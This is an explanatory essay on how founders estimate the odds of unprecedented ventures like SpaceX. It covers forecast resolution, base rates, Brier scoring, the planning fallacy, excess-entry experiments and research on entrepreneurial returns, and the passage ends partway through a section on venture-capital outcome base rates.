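# Founders' odds: forecasting the success of unprecedented ventures

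## What a founder's odds mean and how they are checked

Founders often put a number on their chance of success, and anyone who records these estimates can compare them with what happened. The comparison is hardest for an unprecedented venture, meaning a company or project that attempts something no one, or almost no one in its position, has done before. SpaceX, the rocket maker that Elon Musk founded in 2002, is probably the best-known example. On 12 June 2026, the day its shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange, Musk told employees, "I gave SpaceX less than a 10% chance of succeeding at all" (Gioino, 2026, *‘SpaceX wants to be able to take you to the moon’*). The company ended the day worth $2.1 trillion (Chiu-Tabet, Novet and Kolodny, 2026, *From 10% chance of success to $2 trillion market cap*).

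The stock market listing does not show whether Musk's "less than 10%" was a good estimate, because a venture can succeed whether its chance was 8% or 80%. To judge the estimate, one has to know what event he had in mind and by what date, when he first held that view, and how his other estimates turned out.

### The event and the deadline

Forecasters ask that a question resolve within a set time and with absolute clarity. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose team won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency, calls this the clairvoyance test in *Edge Master Class 2015* (2015). Many serious forecasts fail it. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 prediction that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide"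 means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even Metaculus, a leading forecasting platform, has had to annul about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*.

"Succeeding at all" doesn't specify an event or a deadline. The table lists six things it could mean for a company like SpaceX, with deadlines invented here so that each one can be checked.

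| Meaning of success | A question with a deadline | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| First working product | Does a rocket of its own reach orbit by the end of 2007? | No (September 2008) |
| Survival | Is it still operating five years after its founding? | Yes |
| Profit | Does it report a net profit for 2025? | No |
| Repaying investors | Could an investor from 2015 sell at a gain by mid-2026? | Yes |
| Changing an industry | Does it launch more than half of the world's mass to orbit in 2025? | Yes |
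| The founder's own aim | Do people live on Mars by the end of 2025? | No |

Small changes to a question can change its answer. SpaceX would have met the first deadline if it had been a year later, but only narrowly, since it had lost three rockets in a row and was nearly bankrupt in 2008 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Whether it was profitable depends on the year. The Motley Fool gives a net income of $791 million for 2024 and a loss of $4.9 billion for 2025. The loss is larger when all years are counted. Fortune (2026) reported from the company's prospectus for investors that its accumulated deficit was $41.3 billion at the end of March 2026, including the losses of xAI, Musk's AI company, which SpaceX had absorbed.

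For investors, whether SpaceX has succeeded depends on when they bought. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested about $900 million in 2015, and Chiu-Tabet and colleagues value the stake at about $100 billion after the first day of trading. Someone who bought at the offering price of $135 a share had no such gain to absorb a fall in price. The research firm Morningstar thought the whole company was worth $780 billion, less than half of the $1.77 trillion that the offering price implied. If success means changing an industry, the case looks strong. SpaceX launched more than 80% of global mass to orbit in 2025, according to the Miami Herald, though much of that mass was its own satellites. Musk told former PayPal colleagues in the early 2000s that he was going to colonize Mars, and by that standard SpaceX has not succeeded yet.

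A founder can hold very different odds for these events without contradicting themselves. Suppose they give the company a 50% chance of reaching orbit, a 40% chance of turning a profit if it does, and a 40% chance of transforming the industry if it does both. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 8%. So the founder could truthfully tell one reporter that the odds of reaching orbit are 50% and another that the odds of doing all three are below 10%.

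Tetlock sees a general trade-off here between rigour and relevance. Whether a rocket reaches orbit by a given date is easy to check, but most people care about the larger, vaguer question of whether the company changes anything. Tetlock's remedy is a cluster of small, checkable questions that together bear on the big one, and the table is roughly such a cluster.

### Base rates and the two views

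Once the event is fixed, the next step is to look at how often it has happened before. The base rate is the share of past attempts of a given kind that succeeded, and the reference class is the set of past attempts used to calculate it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came to these ideas partly through an embarrassing experience, which he describes in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. Everyone, including Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, gave an optimistic estimate, between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Fox how similar teams had fared. Fox could recall quite a few, of which about 40% had never finished and none of the rest had taken less than seven years.

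The team's first estimates came from the inside view, a forecast based on the details of one's own plan, such as how many chapters there were to write and how long the first two had taken. Fox's recollection supplied the outside view, a forecast based on how similar attempts turned out. The team had also estimated only when it would finish. It never considered that it might not finish, so it had in effect put that chance at zero.

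The book took eight more years, which was within Fox's range. Kahneman calls this accuracy "surely a fluke" and does not count it as evidence for the outside view, which seems right, since it is one case and the 40% came from one man's memory. He argues only that a forecaster can use a well-chosen reference class to find roughly where the answer lies, then adjust for what is special about the case. People tend not to consult a reference class because they treat their own problem as unique, a tendency Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* in 1993.

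Founders of unprecedented ventures have a better excuse than the textbook team for relying on the inside view, because their problem is closer to unique. On the flight home from a failed attempt to buy rockets in Russia, Musk used a spreadsheet to work out what building one would take, which is a pure example of the inside view. An outside view of SpaceX in 2002 would have needed a reference class, and the candidates (all American start-ups, all private rocket companies, all companies whose founder could put in $100 million) would have given quite different base rates.

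### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated odds match the frequency of outcomes. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Checking this requires grouping many forecasts by their stated probability and counting how many of the events in each group happened. Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* gives an example with 64 forecasts. Of the 16 events given a 25% chance, three happened, or about 19%, which is a decent match. Of the eight events given a 0% chance, two happened.

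Calibration alone doesn't make a good forecaster, however. Kahneman pointed out in Tetlock's class that someone who gives every event a 60% or 40% chance is perfectly calibrated if 60% of the first group and 40% of the second happen, but has told us very little. A good forecaster also has to separate the ventures that will work from those that won't, which Tetlock calls discrimination or resolution.

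The usual measure that takes in both is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. For N forecasts,

Brier score = (1/N) × [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²]

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who says 50% every time earns 0.25. Here are three invented forecasts by one founder:

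| Forecast | Stated chance | What happened | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company reaches orbit within five years | 10% | No (0) | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| It is still operating after five years | 60% | Yes (1) | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| It makes a profit in its sixth year | 80% | No (0) | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.81, which divided by three gives a score of 0.27. That is slightly worse than the score for saying 50% all three times, mainly because of the bold claim about profit. If the founder had said 50% for profit, the score would have been 0.14.

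Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His scale runs from 0 to 2 because he counted the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so one has to halve his figures to compare them with modern ones. He worried that forecasters would game the scoring system by forecasting something other than what they thought would happen.

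Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome removes the incentive to misstate the odds. If a founder believes the chance of success is q but states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q. A founder who believes 10% expects a score of 0.09 by stating 10% and 0.25 by stating 50%. If the gap were not squared, that founder would get the best expected score by stating 0%.

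### Why one outcome settles so little

The score for a single company reveals little about the founder's judgment. If a founder says 10%, the squared gap is 0.81 if the company succeeds, which looks very bad, and 0.01 if it fails, which looks very good. Both outcomes are consistent with a true 10% chance, since such a venture succeeds one time in ten. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% can be refuted by one result. A success does make higher odds somewhat more believable than lower ones, and a later section calculates by how much. Musk's forecast is also harder to score because "less than 10%" covers both 9% and one in a million.

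Hardly any founder starts even ten companies, and ten failures in a row would not show that a 10% estimate was too high. If ten ventures each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 35% probability that all ten fail. It takes 29 failures in a row before the probability of such a run drops below 5%. Four or more successes out of ten would suggest that the estimate is too low, because that happens only about 1% of the time when the true chance is 10%.

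Election forecasting has the same problem. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculate that a forecaster who calls 75% of presidential elections correctly needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone flipping a coin. Telling a forecaster with 89% skill from one with 85% takes 2,588 years.

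Scoring many forecasts about the same company only partly solves this problem. Grimmer and colleagues show that fifty state results from one election amount to far fewer than fifty tests, because the errors are correlated. Errors on the forecasts in the table of meanings would be correlated too, as a company that never reaches orbit is unlikely to repay its investors or change an industry. Under their formula, six such forecasts whose errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.5 would carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

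The practical way to check founders' odds is to average the estimates of hundreds or thousands of founders and compare the result with the share who succeeded. This can show whether founders as a group are too hopeful, but not whether any one founder was.

### When the number was stated, and to whom

All of this assumes that the odds were recorded before the outcome was known, which makes them a dated estimate. Musk's remark at the listing was a recalled estimate, meaning odds that a person later reports having held. Two distortions affect such reports. Hindsight bias is the tendency to remember one's earlier forecast as closer to the outcome than it was. Because SpaceX did well, this bias alone should have raised the figure Musk remembered, so it cannot explain why the figure is so low. A selection effect arises when only some cases are observed, such as those who entered or those who succeeded.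 Founders who gave their company a 10% chance and then went bankrupt have no listing at which to recall those odds, so their estimates are less likely to be reported.

Even a statement made in advance may be impossible to score if it doesn't give a numerical probability. In 2012 Musk told Bloomberg there was "a good chance that SpaceX goes public next year". The event and deadline are clear, and SpaceX missed the deadline by 13 years. But "a good chance" could mean 55%, which gives a squared gap of 0.30, or 90%, which gives 0.81.

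The audience also matters, because a speaker may state a number that differs from their private belief. *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (Wang, April 2026) covers the risks SpaceX disclosed in its filing before the listing. The company warned investors that its plans for data centers in space and settlements on the moon and Mars relied on unproven technology and might never be profitable, which was far more cautious than what Musk had been saying in public. But companies are not always cautious in legal documents. SpaceX called the Mars timeline "improbable" in its prospectus, yet in the same document it put its total addressable market, the most it could sell if it won every customer, at $28.5 trillion.

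Investors can accept low odds because they care about the break-even probability, the chance of success at which a venture's expected payoff equals its cost. A stake that returns 111 times the money on success, as Alphabet's roughly did, and nothing on failure breaks even at 1 in 111, or 0.9%, if one ignores the years of waiting. A 10% chance is excellent for that investor. An engineer deciding whether to leave a secure job may view the same 10% very differently, so a founder who wants to hire that engineer has a reason to state a higher figure.

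In Tetlock's class, the political scientist Robert Axelrod observed that being right after saying 95% is fine, but being right after saying 100% makes someone the person to go to. Kahneman agreed that a person who believes 95% may do best to say 100%. Tetlock's forecasters had a Brier score to discourage this exaggeration. Founders mostly have no such score, and a confident number attracts money and staff years before anyone can check it.

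## How founders arrive at their odds

The founder of an unprecedented venture has little to base a forecast on except the plan. The usual way to estimate a plan's chance of success is to split it into stages, judge the chance of getting through each one, and combine the results.

### Multiplying the stages

Suppose a rocket start-up has to raise money, build a working engine, assemble a rocket, reach orbit and then sell enough launches to stay in business. The founder gives each stage an 80% chance. If the stages are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds of the next, the chance of getting through all five is

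0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

A founder who is fairly confident about every part of the plan should still expect a two-in-three chance of failure. Even odds as low as Musk's "less than 10%" don't require pessimism about any one stage, since five stages with a 63% chance of success each give an overall chance of 9.9%.

Small errors in the estimates for each stage compound. Five stages at 80% give a 33% chance of success, while five at 70% give 17% and five at 90% give 59%, so a founder who is ten points off on every stage can be wrong by a factor of nearly two. Leaving out a stage also inflates the estimate, since a sixth stage at 80% would lower the 33% to 26%.

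A company's stages are rarely independent, because they all depend on the same people, money and market. A team that can build the engine can probably build the rocket. In the table, each stage has an 80% chance of success, and only how the stages are linked changes.

| How the stages are linked | Chance of getting through all five |
|---|---|
| Independent | 33% |
| The company is equally likely to be strong (95% at every stage) or weak (65% at every stage) | 44% |
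| One shared cause, such as whether the basic design works, decides all five | 80% |
| The budget covers only four stages, and any of the five is equally likely to go short | 0% |

The last row is an extreme case, but a shared budget has the same kind of effect. Money a founder spends to rescue the engine is no longer available for the launch site, so success at one stage can lower the odds at another.

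To allow for this, the founder can estimate each stage assuming the earlier ones have gone well. Multiplying those estimates introduces no error, whether or not the stages are independent. In the second row of the table, the estimates would be 80%, 83%, 85%, 88% and 90%, because each success makes it more likely that the company is one of the strong ones. Their product is 44%. The common mistake is to estimate every stage as things look today and then multiply as if the later estimates already assumed the earlier successes.

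Second attempts change the result even more. If a company can try each stage twice, with an 80% chance of success each time, its chance of getting through a stage is 96% and its chance of getting through all five is 82%. SpaceX needed four launches to reach orbit, so anyone who had allowed for only one would have counted the company as a failure after the first. But more attempts cost money, and SpaceX had nearly run out in 2008.

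Multiplying the odds of each stage can give a figure that is too low if the founder ignores causes that the stages share and the chance of a second attempt, or too high if the founder leaves out stages or overrates the odds of passing them. Research on how people plan mostly suggests that overestimates are more common.

### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, what it will cost and how likely it is to fail, even when they know that similar projects went badly. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term in the 1970s.

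Founders overestimate their odds partly because a plan describes a single path on which everything listed happens. It leaves out events such as a supplier's bankruptcy or a regulator's delay because each is unlikely, but there are many of them. If twenty independent mishaps each have a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will occur. If each would be fatal to the venture, a founder who took them into account would have to cut the 33% from the five stages to 12%.

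In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo linked this to the habit of treating one's own problem as unique. They argued that the habit makes forecasts too bold, as it did for the textbook team, but also makes choices too timid, because people judge each risk alone and forget that risks average out over many decisions.

An example shows how much this timidity can matter. A venture with a 10% chance of returning 20 times the money is a frightening single bet, because it loses everything nine times in ten. But if the outcomes are independent, someone who puts equal sums into 30 such ventures has an 82% chance of at least getting the money back, because two successes are enough. The two biases have opposite effects, and a founder can overestimate the odds while still being too cautious about taking them.

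People can have the right figure and still not use it. After Kahneman's curriculum team heard how badly similar teams had fared, the expert said, when asked, that nothing set this team apart favourably and that it was slightly below average in resources and potential, according to a passage from the 1993 paper reproduced in the LessWrong forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*. The members were professionals in the logic of forecasting, and none disputed that the figures applied, but they stopped discussing them and carried on. "We should have quit that day," Kahneman wrote later in McKinsey Quarterly. By the time the textbook was finished, the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used it.

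The team had a reasonable estimate within its first year, so it is hard to call this a failure of estimation. Its members had already decided to write the book, and the estimate came too late to change their minds. Many founders probably also work out their odds after they have committed themselves.

### Forgetting that rivals are skilled too

A founder can also judge their own abilities correctly and still get the odds wrong by misjudging who they will compete with. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested this in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). A large majority of people rate themselves above average on almost any desirable trait, such as driving ability, and Camerer and Lovallo asked whether this leads too many people to enter a market.

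Each session had between 12 and 16 players. In every round, the players decided at the same time, without talking to each other, whether to enter a market that had room for two, four, six or eight winners. Anyone who stayed out neither won nor lost money. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and each of the other entrants lost $10. When the market had room for four, the winners received $20, $15, $10 and $5. Nine entrants would then break even as a group, because the five losers would lose a total of $50. If 11 people entered, the group would lose $20.

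In half of the rounds, chance decided the ranking. In the other half, the ranking depended on how well entrants did on puzzles or trivia questions, which they answered only after all the entry decisions were over. After each round, players learned how many people had entered but not their own rank. For some sessions, the researchers told volunteers beforehand that skill at trivia would affect their earnings, so most of those who turned up thought they were good at it.

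More people entered when skill decided the ranking than when chance did. The gap was largest among players who had volunteered knowing that skill would count. In those sessions, the entrants as a group usually made money in the chance rounds and lost it in most of the skill rounds.

The experiment also tested whether players had simply underestimated how many others would enter. Camerer and Lovallo paid them for accurate forecasts of the number, and the forecasts were fairly good. Many entrants therefore expected the average entrant to lose money but expected to do better than average themselves. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. The players knew that they were better at trivia than most people, but they forgot that everyone else in the room had also come because they were good at trivia.

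Founders can easily make the same mistake by comparing themselves with people who aren't competing with them. Suppose a founder is a better engineer than 90% of engineers and enters a market with room for four companies. If the ten rival founders are just as good, the founder's chance of being among the four is 4 in 11, or 36%.

It is less clear whether this applies to unprecedented ventures, because the effect seems to depend on how hard the task is. In later market-entry games, too many people entered markets where the task was easy, and too few entered markets where it was hard. People tend to overestimate how well they will do on a hard task, but they overestimate others even more, so they rank themselves too low. A founder attempting something as hard as building an orbital rocket may therefore be too optimistic about the engineering but not about how they compare with competitors.

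### When it pays to start

Once the founder has an estimate, the simplest entry rule is to start if

estimated chance of success × payoff on success > cost

If the payoff is M times the stake and failure returns nothing, the break-even probability is 1/M. Whether an accurate founder should start depends heavily on M. Take ventures whose true chance of success is 10%:

- **A payoff of 8 times the stake.** The break-even probability is 1/8, or 12.5%. Each dollar put in returns 80 cents on average, so a founder who knows that the odds are 10% stays out. Only founders who overestimate the odds start.
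- **A payoff of 20 times the stake.** The break-even probability is 5%, and each dollar returns two dollars on average. A founder who says 10% can start without any optimism, and so could one who thought the odds were only 6%.

This creates a selection effect at entry. If a third of would-be founders estimate their chance of success at 4%, a third at 10% and a third at 16%, while the true chance is 10% for all of them, their average estimate is exactly right. The table shows which of them would start at different payoffs.

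| Payoff on success | Break-even probability | Who starts | Their average estimate | How often they succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times the stake | 12.5% | Only those who say 16% | 16% | 10% |
| 20 times | 5% | Those who say 10% or 16% | 13% | 10% |
| 50 times | 2% | Everyone | 10% | 10% |

The entrants in the first row are much too hopeful even though nobody has a general tendency toward optimism. The effect shrinks as the payoff rises, because a large enough payoff leads pessimists to enter too. So we should expect more overestimation among people who open ordinary businesses with modest upside than among founders of companies that could be worth billions. A founder of the second kind can consistently give low odds and still decide to start.

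Eric Van den Steen made a related argument in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004). In his model, people have different beliefs about which actions will work, and each person picks the action they think is most likely to succeed. People therefore tend to pick actions whose odds they have overestimated. Suppose a founder has five business ideas, each with a true chance of 10%, and that each estimate is again equally likely to be 4%, 10% or 16%. The founder will rate at least one idea at 16% about 87% of the time. On average, the founder will give the chosen idea a 15% chance, although the estimates across all five ideas average 10%.

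Van den Steen derives several other familiar biases from the same mechanism. One is that people who have chosen this way tend to credit their successes to the choice and blame their failures on outside events. Someone who overestimated the idea will be surprised when it fails, and bad luck will seem the natural explanation. A founder who reasons like this learns little from a first failure and may start the next company expecting the same odds.

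Overoptimism is rational in Van den Steen's model only because the agents are assumed to start from different beliefs and to regard each other as mistaken. If founders instead treated their estimates as noisy measurements of the same thing, a rational founder would correct for the noise. Knowing that such ventures succeed 10% of the time and that people's estimates scatter around that figure, the founder would lower an estimate of 16% toward 10%, and most of the bias would disappear. The model therefore explains overoptimism among people who trust their own judgment over the crowd's, which probably describes many people who start unprecedented ventures.

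Founders can also go wrong by learning from a filtered set of examples. In Jehiel's *Investment strategy and selection bias* (2018), investors look up how earlier projects that seemed equally promising to them turned out, and invest if the average return was higher than the cost. But they can only look up projects that somebody carried out. Suppose 100 ideas look equally good to a founder. Other people, who had their own information, launched the 40 they thought best and dropped the rest. Of the 40, 12 succeeded, and three of the other 60 would have. The founder sees a success rate of 30%, but the true rate for ideas that look this good to the founder is 15%. In Jehiel's model, investors are therefore too optimistic and invest too much. Adding fully rational investors makes the others even more optimistic, because the rational ones carry out only good projects and so improve the record the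 others see.

Selection can produce overoptimistic founders from an unbiased population, so a survey of founders alone can't show that they are unusually hopeful people. A similar doubt applies to the market-entry experiment. Players had nothing to disagree about when chance decided the ranking, but in the skill rounds, those who happened to overrate themselves were the most likely to enter. Testing whether founders are unusually hopeful requires estimates from people who considered starting a company and didn't, and few studies have those.

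### Whether the payoffs justify the risk

The entry rule only helps if founders have some idea of the payoff. Economists have disagreed for more than two decades about how good the payoff is, partly because they have been measuring different things.

Barton Hamilton found in *Does entrepreneurship pay?* (2000) that most entrepreneurs started out earning less than they would have in a job, and that their earnings grew more slowly. After ten years in business, the median gap was 35%. Hamilton ruled out the explanation that less able employees are the ones who leave to work for themselves, and concluded that people must value something about self-employment other than money. Average earnings looked better than the median because a small number of people did very well.

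Two years later, Tobias Moskowitz and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen's *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment* (2002) examined what founders earned on the money they had invested, using US household surveys from 1989 to 1998 and national accounts going back to 1952. About 75% of all equity in private companies belonged to households for whom it made up at least half of their net worth, and those households typically kept most of it in one company that they helped to run. Only about 34% of private firms survived their first ten years. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen estimated that an investor would normally want about ten percentage points a year more than the public stock market returned for taking on that much risk in one company, but the average return was no higher than the market's.

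Returns varied very widely around the averages. Even among owners whose companies had survived, about 30% would have done better with a stock market index fund. When Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen weighted the survivors by initial investment, the median owner trailed the market by two points a year, while the mean was 24 points ahead of it because of a few large winners.

Putting so much wealth into one company raises the break-even probability well above 1/M. Under logarithmic utility, a standard model of caution, a founder minds losing half their wealth as much as they would enjoy doubling it. A founder who stakes half their wealth on a payoff of 20 times the stake then needs a 23% chance of success, rather than 5%, for the bet to be worthwhile. One who stakes a tenth needs 9%. On these assumptions, a founder who estimates a 10% chance should start if they are rich enough to risk only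 a small share of their wealth, and otherwise needs another reason to start.

Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen suggested overoptimism as one such reason. Surviving owners did so well on average that a founder would think the investment was excellent just by overestimating the chance of survival. Founders do give high odds of survival in surveys. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen also considered that founders may know more about their own prospects than the averages show. That would make starting a good deal for some founders but an even worse deal for the others, since the overall average stays the same.

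Later data have weakened the puzzle. A researcher who applied the same method to newer surveys found that private equity returned much more than public shares throughout 1999 to 2007, and that the two returns were much closer from 2008 to 2010. The original finding came largely from the 1990s, when the stock market did unusually well.

### The value of being able to stop

Gustavo Manso raised a more basic objection in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* (2016). The earlier studies compared the self-employed with employees as if a founder had to choose one or the other for good. In practice, someone can try a business and return to a job if it goes badly. A comparison of yearly earnings leaves out the value of that option.

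Suppose a job pays $100,000 a year, or $1 million over ten years. A business would pay $50,000 a year for two years. After that, it has a 10% chance of paying $250,000 a year and a 90% chance of staying at $50,000. Someone who must stick with the business for the full ten years can expect $660,000, much less than the job pays. Someone who can go back to the job after two years can expect $1.02 million, slightly more than the job pays. The option to quit lowers the break-even probability from 31% to about 8%, so a founder who gives the business a 10% chance is right to try it.

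The example also shows why a survey could miss this. If 100 people tried such a business every year, at any time there would be 200 people in their first two years, earning $50,000 each, and 80 successful owners earning $250,000 each. The median self-employed person would earn half of what the job pays, even though the average would be $107,000 and everyone had made a sensible decision. The survey would count the people who went back to jobs as ordinary employees.

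Manso looked for this pattern in the earnings of more than 5,000 Americans between 1979 and 2012. According to a think tank's summary of the work, the John Locke Foundation's *Another benefit of the entrepreneurial spirit* (2016), self-employment often led to higher wages when people returned to a job elsewhere. Dillon and Stanton estimated lifetime earnings on the assumption that people can move in and out of self-employment and gradually learn how much they can earn from it. They found the option to return to paid work valuable enough to reverse the earlier result for the median male worker, who could expect to gain from trying self-employment.

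This doesn't fully explain Hamilton's 35% earnings gap, which was for people still in business after ten years. They had had plenty of time to learn that a job would pay more, and the option to quit can't be worth much to someone who doesn't use it. Either they had reasons other than money, or the surveys understated what they earned.

The newest evidence favours the second explanation, at least for the people who earn most of the money. Using US tax records, Bhandari, Kass and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship* that the self-employed earned significantly more on average than similar employees, and that their incomes grew faster. According to *The Earnings of Self-Employed Workers*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, employees' income peaked at about $75,000 around the age of 50, and the self-employed earned roughly $45,000 more than that in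 their best years. Earlier surveys had small samples, followed people for only a few years and capped the highest recorded incomes, which hid how much the most successful people earned.

The disagreement is also about whose experience to measure. The Minneapolis Fed's *Tax data reveal rewards and risks of self-employment* explains that the researchers followed the typical dollar earned in self-employment, not the typical entrepreneur. That dollar belongs to someone with a successful business. Hamilton's typical entrepreneur was in the middle of the earnings ranking. Both findings could be right, and someone deciding whether to start a business needs to know both, since they can't tell in advance where in that ranking they will end up.

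The kind of business matters too. 80,000 Hours' *What the literature says about the earnings of entrepreneurs* (2016), a review by a careers-advice organisation, describes a study of salaried workers who moved into incorporated self-employment (running a business with its own legal identity). They went on to earn 18% more per hour than people who had been on the same pay but stayed in salaried jobs, after allowing for education, intelligence and personality. Such businesses are closer to what people usually mean by a start-up than a self-employed plumber's business is. But most are still conventional, so none of these figures is much help in estimating the payoff from building a rocket company.

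The nearest comparison for an unprecedented venture is the companies that venture capital funds invest in. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) describes how the vast majority of these investments return less than the fund put in, and the profit comes from one great success among many investments. Even professional investors can't tell beforehand which investment that will be, and they deal with this partly by funding companies one stage at a time.

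Funding in stages can make the earlier venture, with 10% odds and a payoff of 8 times the stake, worth backing. Suppose the plan costs $100 million, spread evenly over five stages with a 63% chance each. An investor who pays everything at the start spends $100 million for an expected payoff of $79 million. One who pays for each stage only if the previous one worked can expect to spend about $49 million for the same expected payoff. Later stages usually cost more than early ones, which makes the saving larger. So a founder who correctly estimates the odds at 10% might reasonably start even if the payoff is only 8 times the total cost, provided that early failures are cheap and easy to recognise. This is hard to achieve in rocketry, where a company may have to spend most of its money before it learns from its first launch whether the design works.

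### Motives other than money

If founders get something from the attempt itself, the entry rule needs another term:

estimated chance of success × payoff + value of having tried > cost

Suppose a founder values having tried at 30% of the stake, whether or not the venture succeeds. If success pays 8 times the stake, the break-even probability falls from 12.5% to 8.75%, so the founder now has a reason to start even with an estimated 10% chance of success.

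It is hard to know how much founders value the non-financial benefits of running a firm. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen cite a 1992 census survey in which over 21% of business owners named being their own boss as the main reason for starting the firm. The two economists calculated how much non-financial benefits would have to be worth to make up the ten points of missing return. For the median owner, weighted by the size of the holding, it came to about $460,000 a year, or 143% of household income. They thought this might not be unreasonable, since many financial economists give up large sums to stay in universities. Bhandari and colleagues, however, found that non-financial motives played only a limited role in the choice to become self-employed. Their method gives most weight to people who earn a lot, so it may miss the motives of those who earn little and carry on anyway.

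Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has described a decision that rested almost entirely on this term. In 1994, he was thinking of leaving a well-paid job at the hedge fund D. E. Shaw to sell books online. He imagined looking back at age 80 and asked which choice he would regret. He decided he wouldn't regret having tried and failed, but would always regret not having tried. He called this a regret minimization framework.

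Bezos's test gives the same answer whether the chance of success is 5% or 30%, as long as failure would leave no lasting regret. That is why he could start Amazon while thinking it would probably fail, and why we can't infer the odds he believed in from his decision. The test works best for someone with little to lose. A founder who would have to sell the family house might well regret failing, and would need to consider the odds.

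Some founders also have an aim that they think only their company will pursue. Musk wanted people to live on Mars, and he may have valued even a small chance of bringing that about more than a large chance of an ordinary profit. Another possible motive is a taste for bets with a small chance of a huge win. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen listed this among their possible explanations, but noted that people can get such bets more easily by trading stock options.

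### Reasons to state a different number

The clearest incentive for founders to exaggerate their odds is that investors who believe the odds are higher will accept a smaller share of the company for the same money. Suppose a founder needs $2 million and the company will be worth $100 million if it succeeds. Leaving aside the risk and the years of waiting, an investor who believes the odds are 10% values the company at $10 million today and will want a fifth of it. An investor who believes the odds are 20% values it at $20 million and will accept a tenth.

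Founders may also exaggerate because they think confidence helps the team succeed. Elizabeth Tenney, Jennifer Logg and Don Moore tested that belief in *(Too) optimistic about optimism* (2015). Participants recommended more optimism to people who were carrying out a decision than to people who were still making one. In practice, optimism made people persist for longer, but it improved their performance less than participants had expected. Persistence may be what matters for a rocket company that needs a fourth launch after three failures, but in other companies it may just mean losing more money before giving up.

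The distinction between deciding and doing suggests that a founder's stated odds might change with the stage of the company. A founder could honestly estimate a 10% chance of success while deciding whether to start, and later tell the staff that they are going to succeed.

Founders also have reasons to give lower odds. A founder who takes money from friends and relatives may want them to be ready to lose it, and low odds put off those who can't afford to. Written warnings give a company some protection if investors later sue. Low odds also protect a founder's reputation, because someone who said 10% looks rightly cautious if the venture fails and brave or brilliant if it succeeds.

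A founder whose payoff would be very large loses little by stating low odds. Investors who could make 100 times their money will invest at 10% as readily as at 40%, though they will want a larger share of the company. Someone opening a restaurant, with a possible payoff of perhaps three times the stake, has to persuade a lender that the odds are above 33%. Founders of ordinary businesses therefore have more reason to state high odds than founders of unprecedented ones do, whatever they believe.

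## Finding a base rate for something new

Founders have reasons to state odds that differ from what they believe, so anyone checking those odds needs an independent estimate. The obvious source is a base rate, which for an unprecedented venture has to come from attempts that resemble it only in part.

### From all new firms to first-of-a-kind projects

A forecaster can start with a wide reference class and narrow it. In 2002, for example, SpaceX could be classed as a new American firm, a start-up aiming for very fast growth, a hardware company that had to spend heavily before it could sell anything, or a first-of-a-kind project. Each narrower class resembles the venture more closely but has fewer members and poorer data.

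There are very good data on how long new firms in general survive. Axios (2025) reported from federal data that 51.6% of US businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still open in March 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024) gives the ten-year figure. Only about 13% last three decades, according to Sherwood News (2025). These figures leave out some early failures, such as a rocket company that folded before hiring anyone, because the Bureau dates a business from the quarter in which it first reports having employees.

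For start-ups that raise venture capital, survival matters less than whether investors can sell their shares at a profit. In *Venture Capital as Portfolios of Compound Options*, Hillenbrand and Stafford (2025) traced 38,796 US start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1981 and 2016.

| Outcome | Share of start-ups |
|---|---|
| Went public | 8.3% |
| Sold for at least five times the first funding round | 4.5% |
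| Sold for less, or at an unknown price | 22.5% |
| Written off | 64.7% |

The last row is partly guesswork. The data record only 918 of the 25,080 write-offs. The other 24,162 companies had no recorded exit, and Hillenbrand and Stafford assumed that they had failed. Most of them probably had, but excluding all 24,162 would raise the share that went public from 8.3% to 22%.

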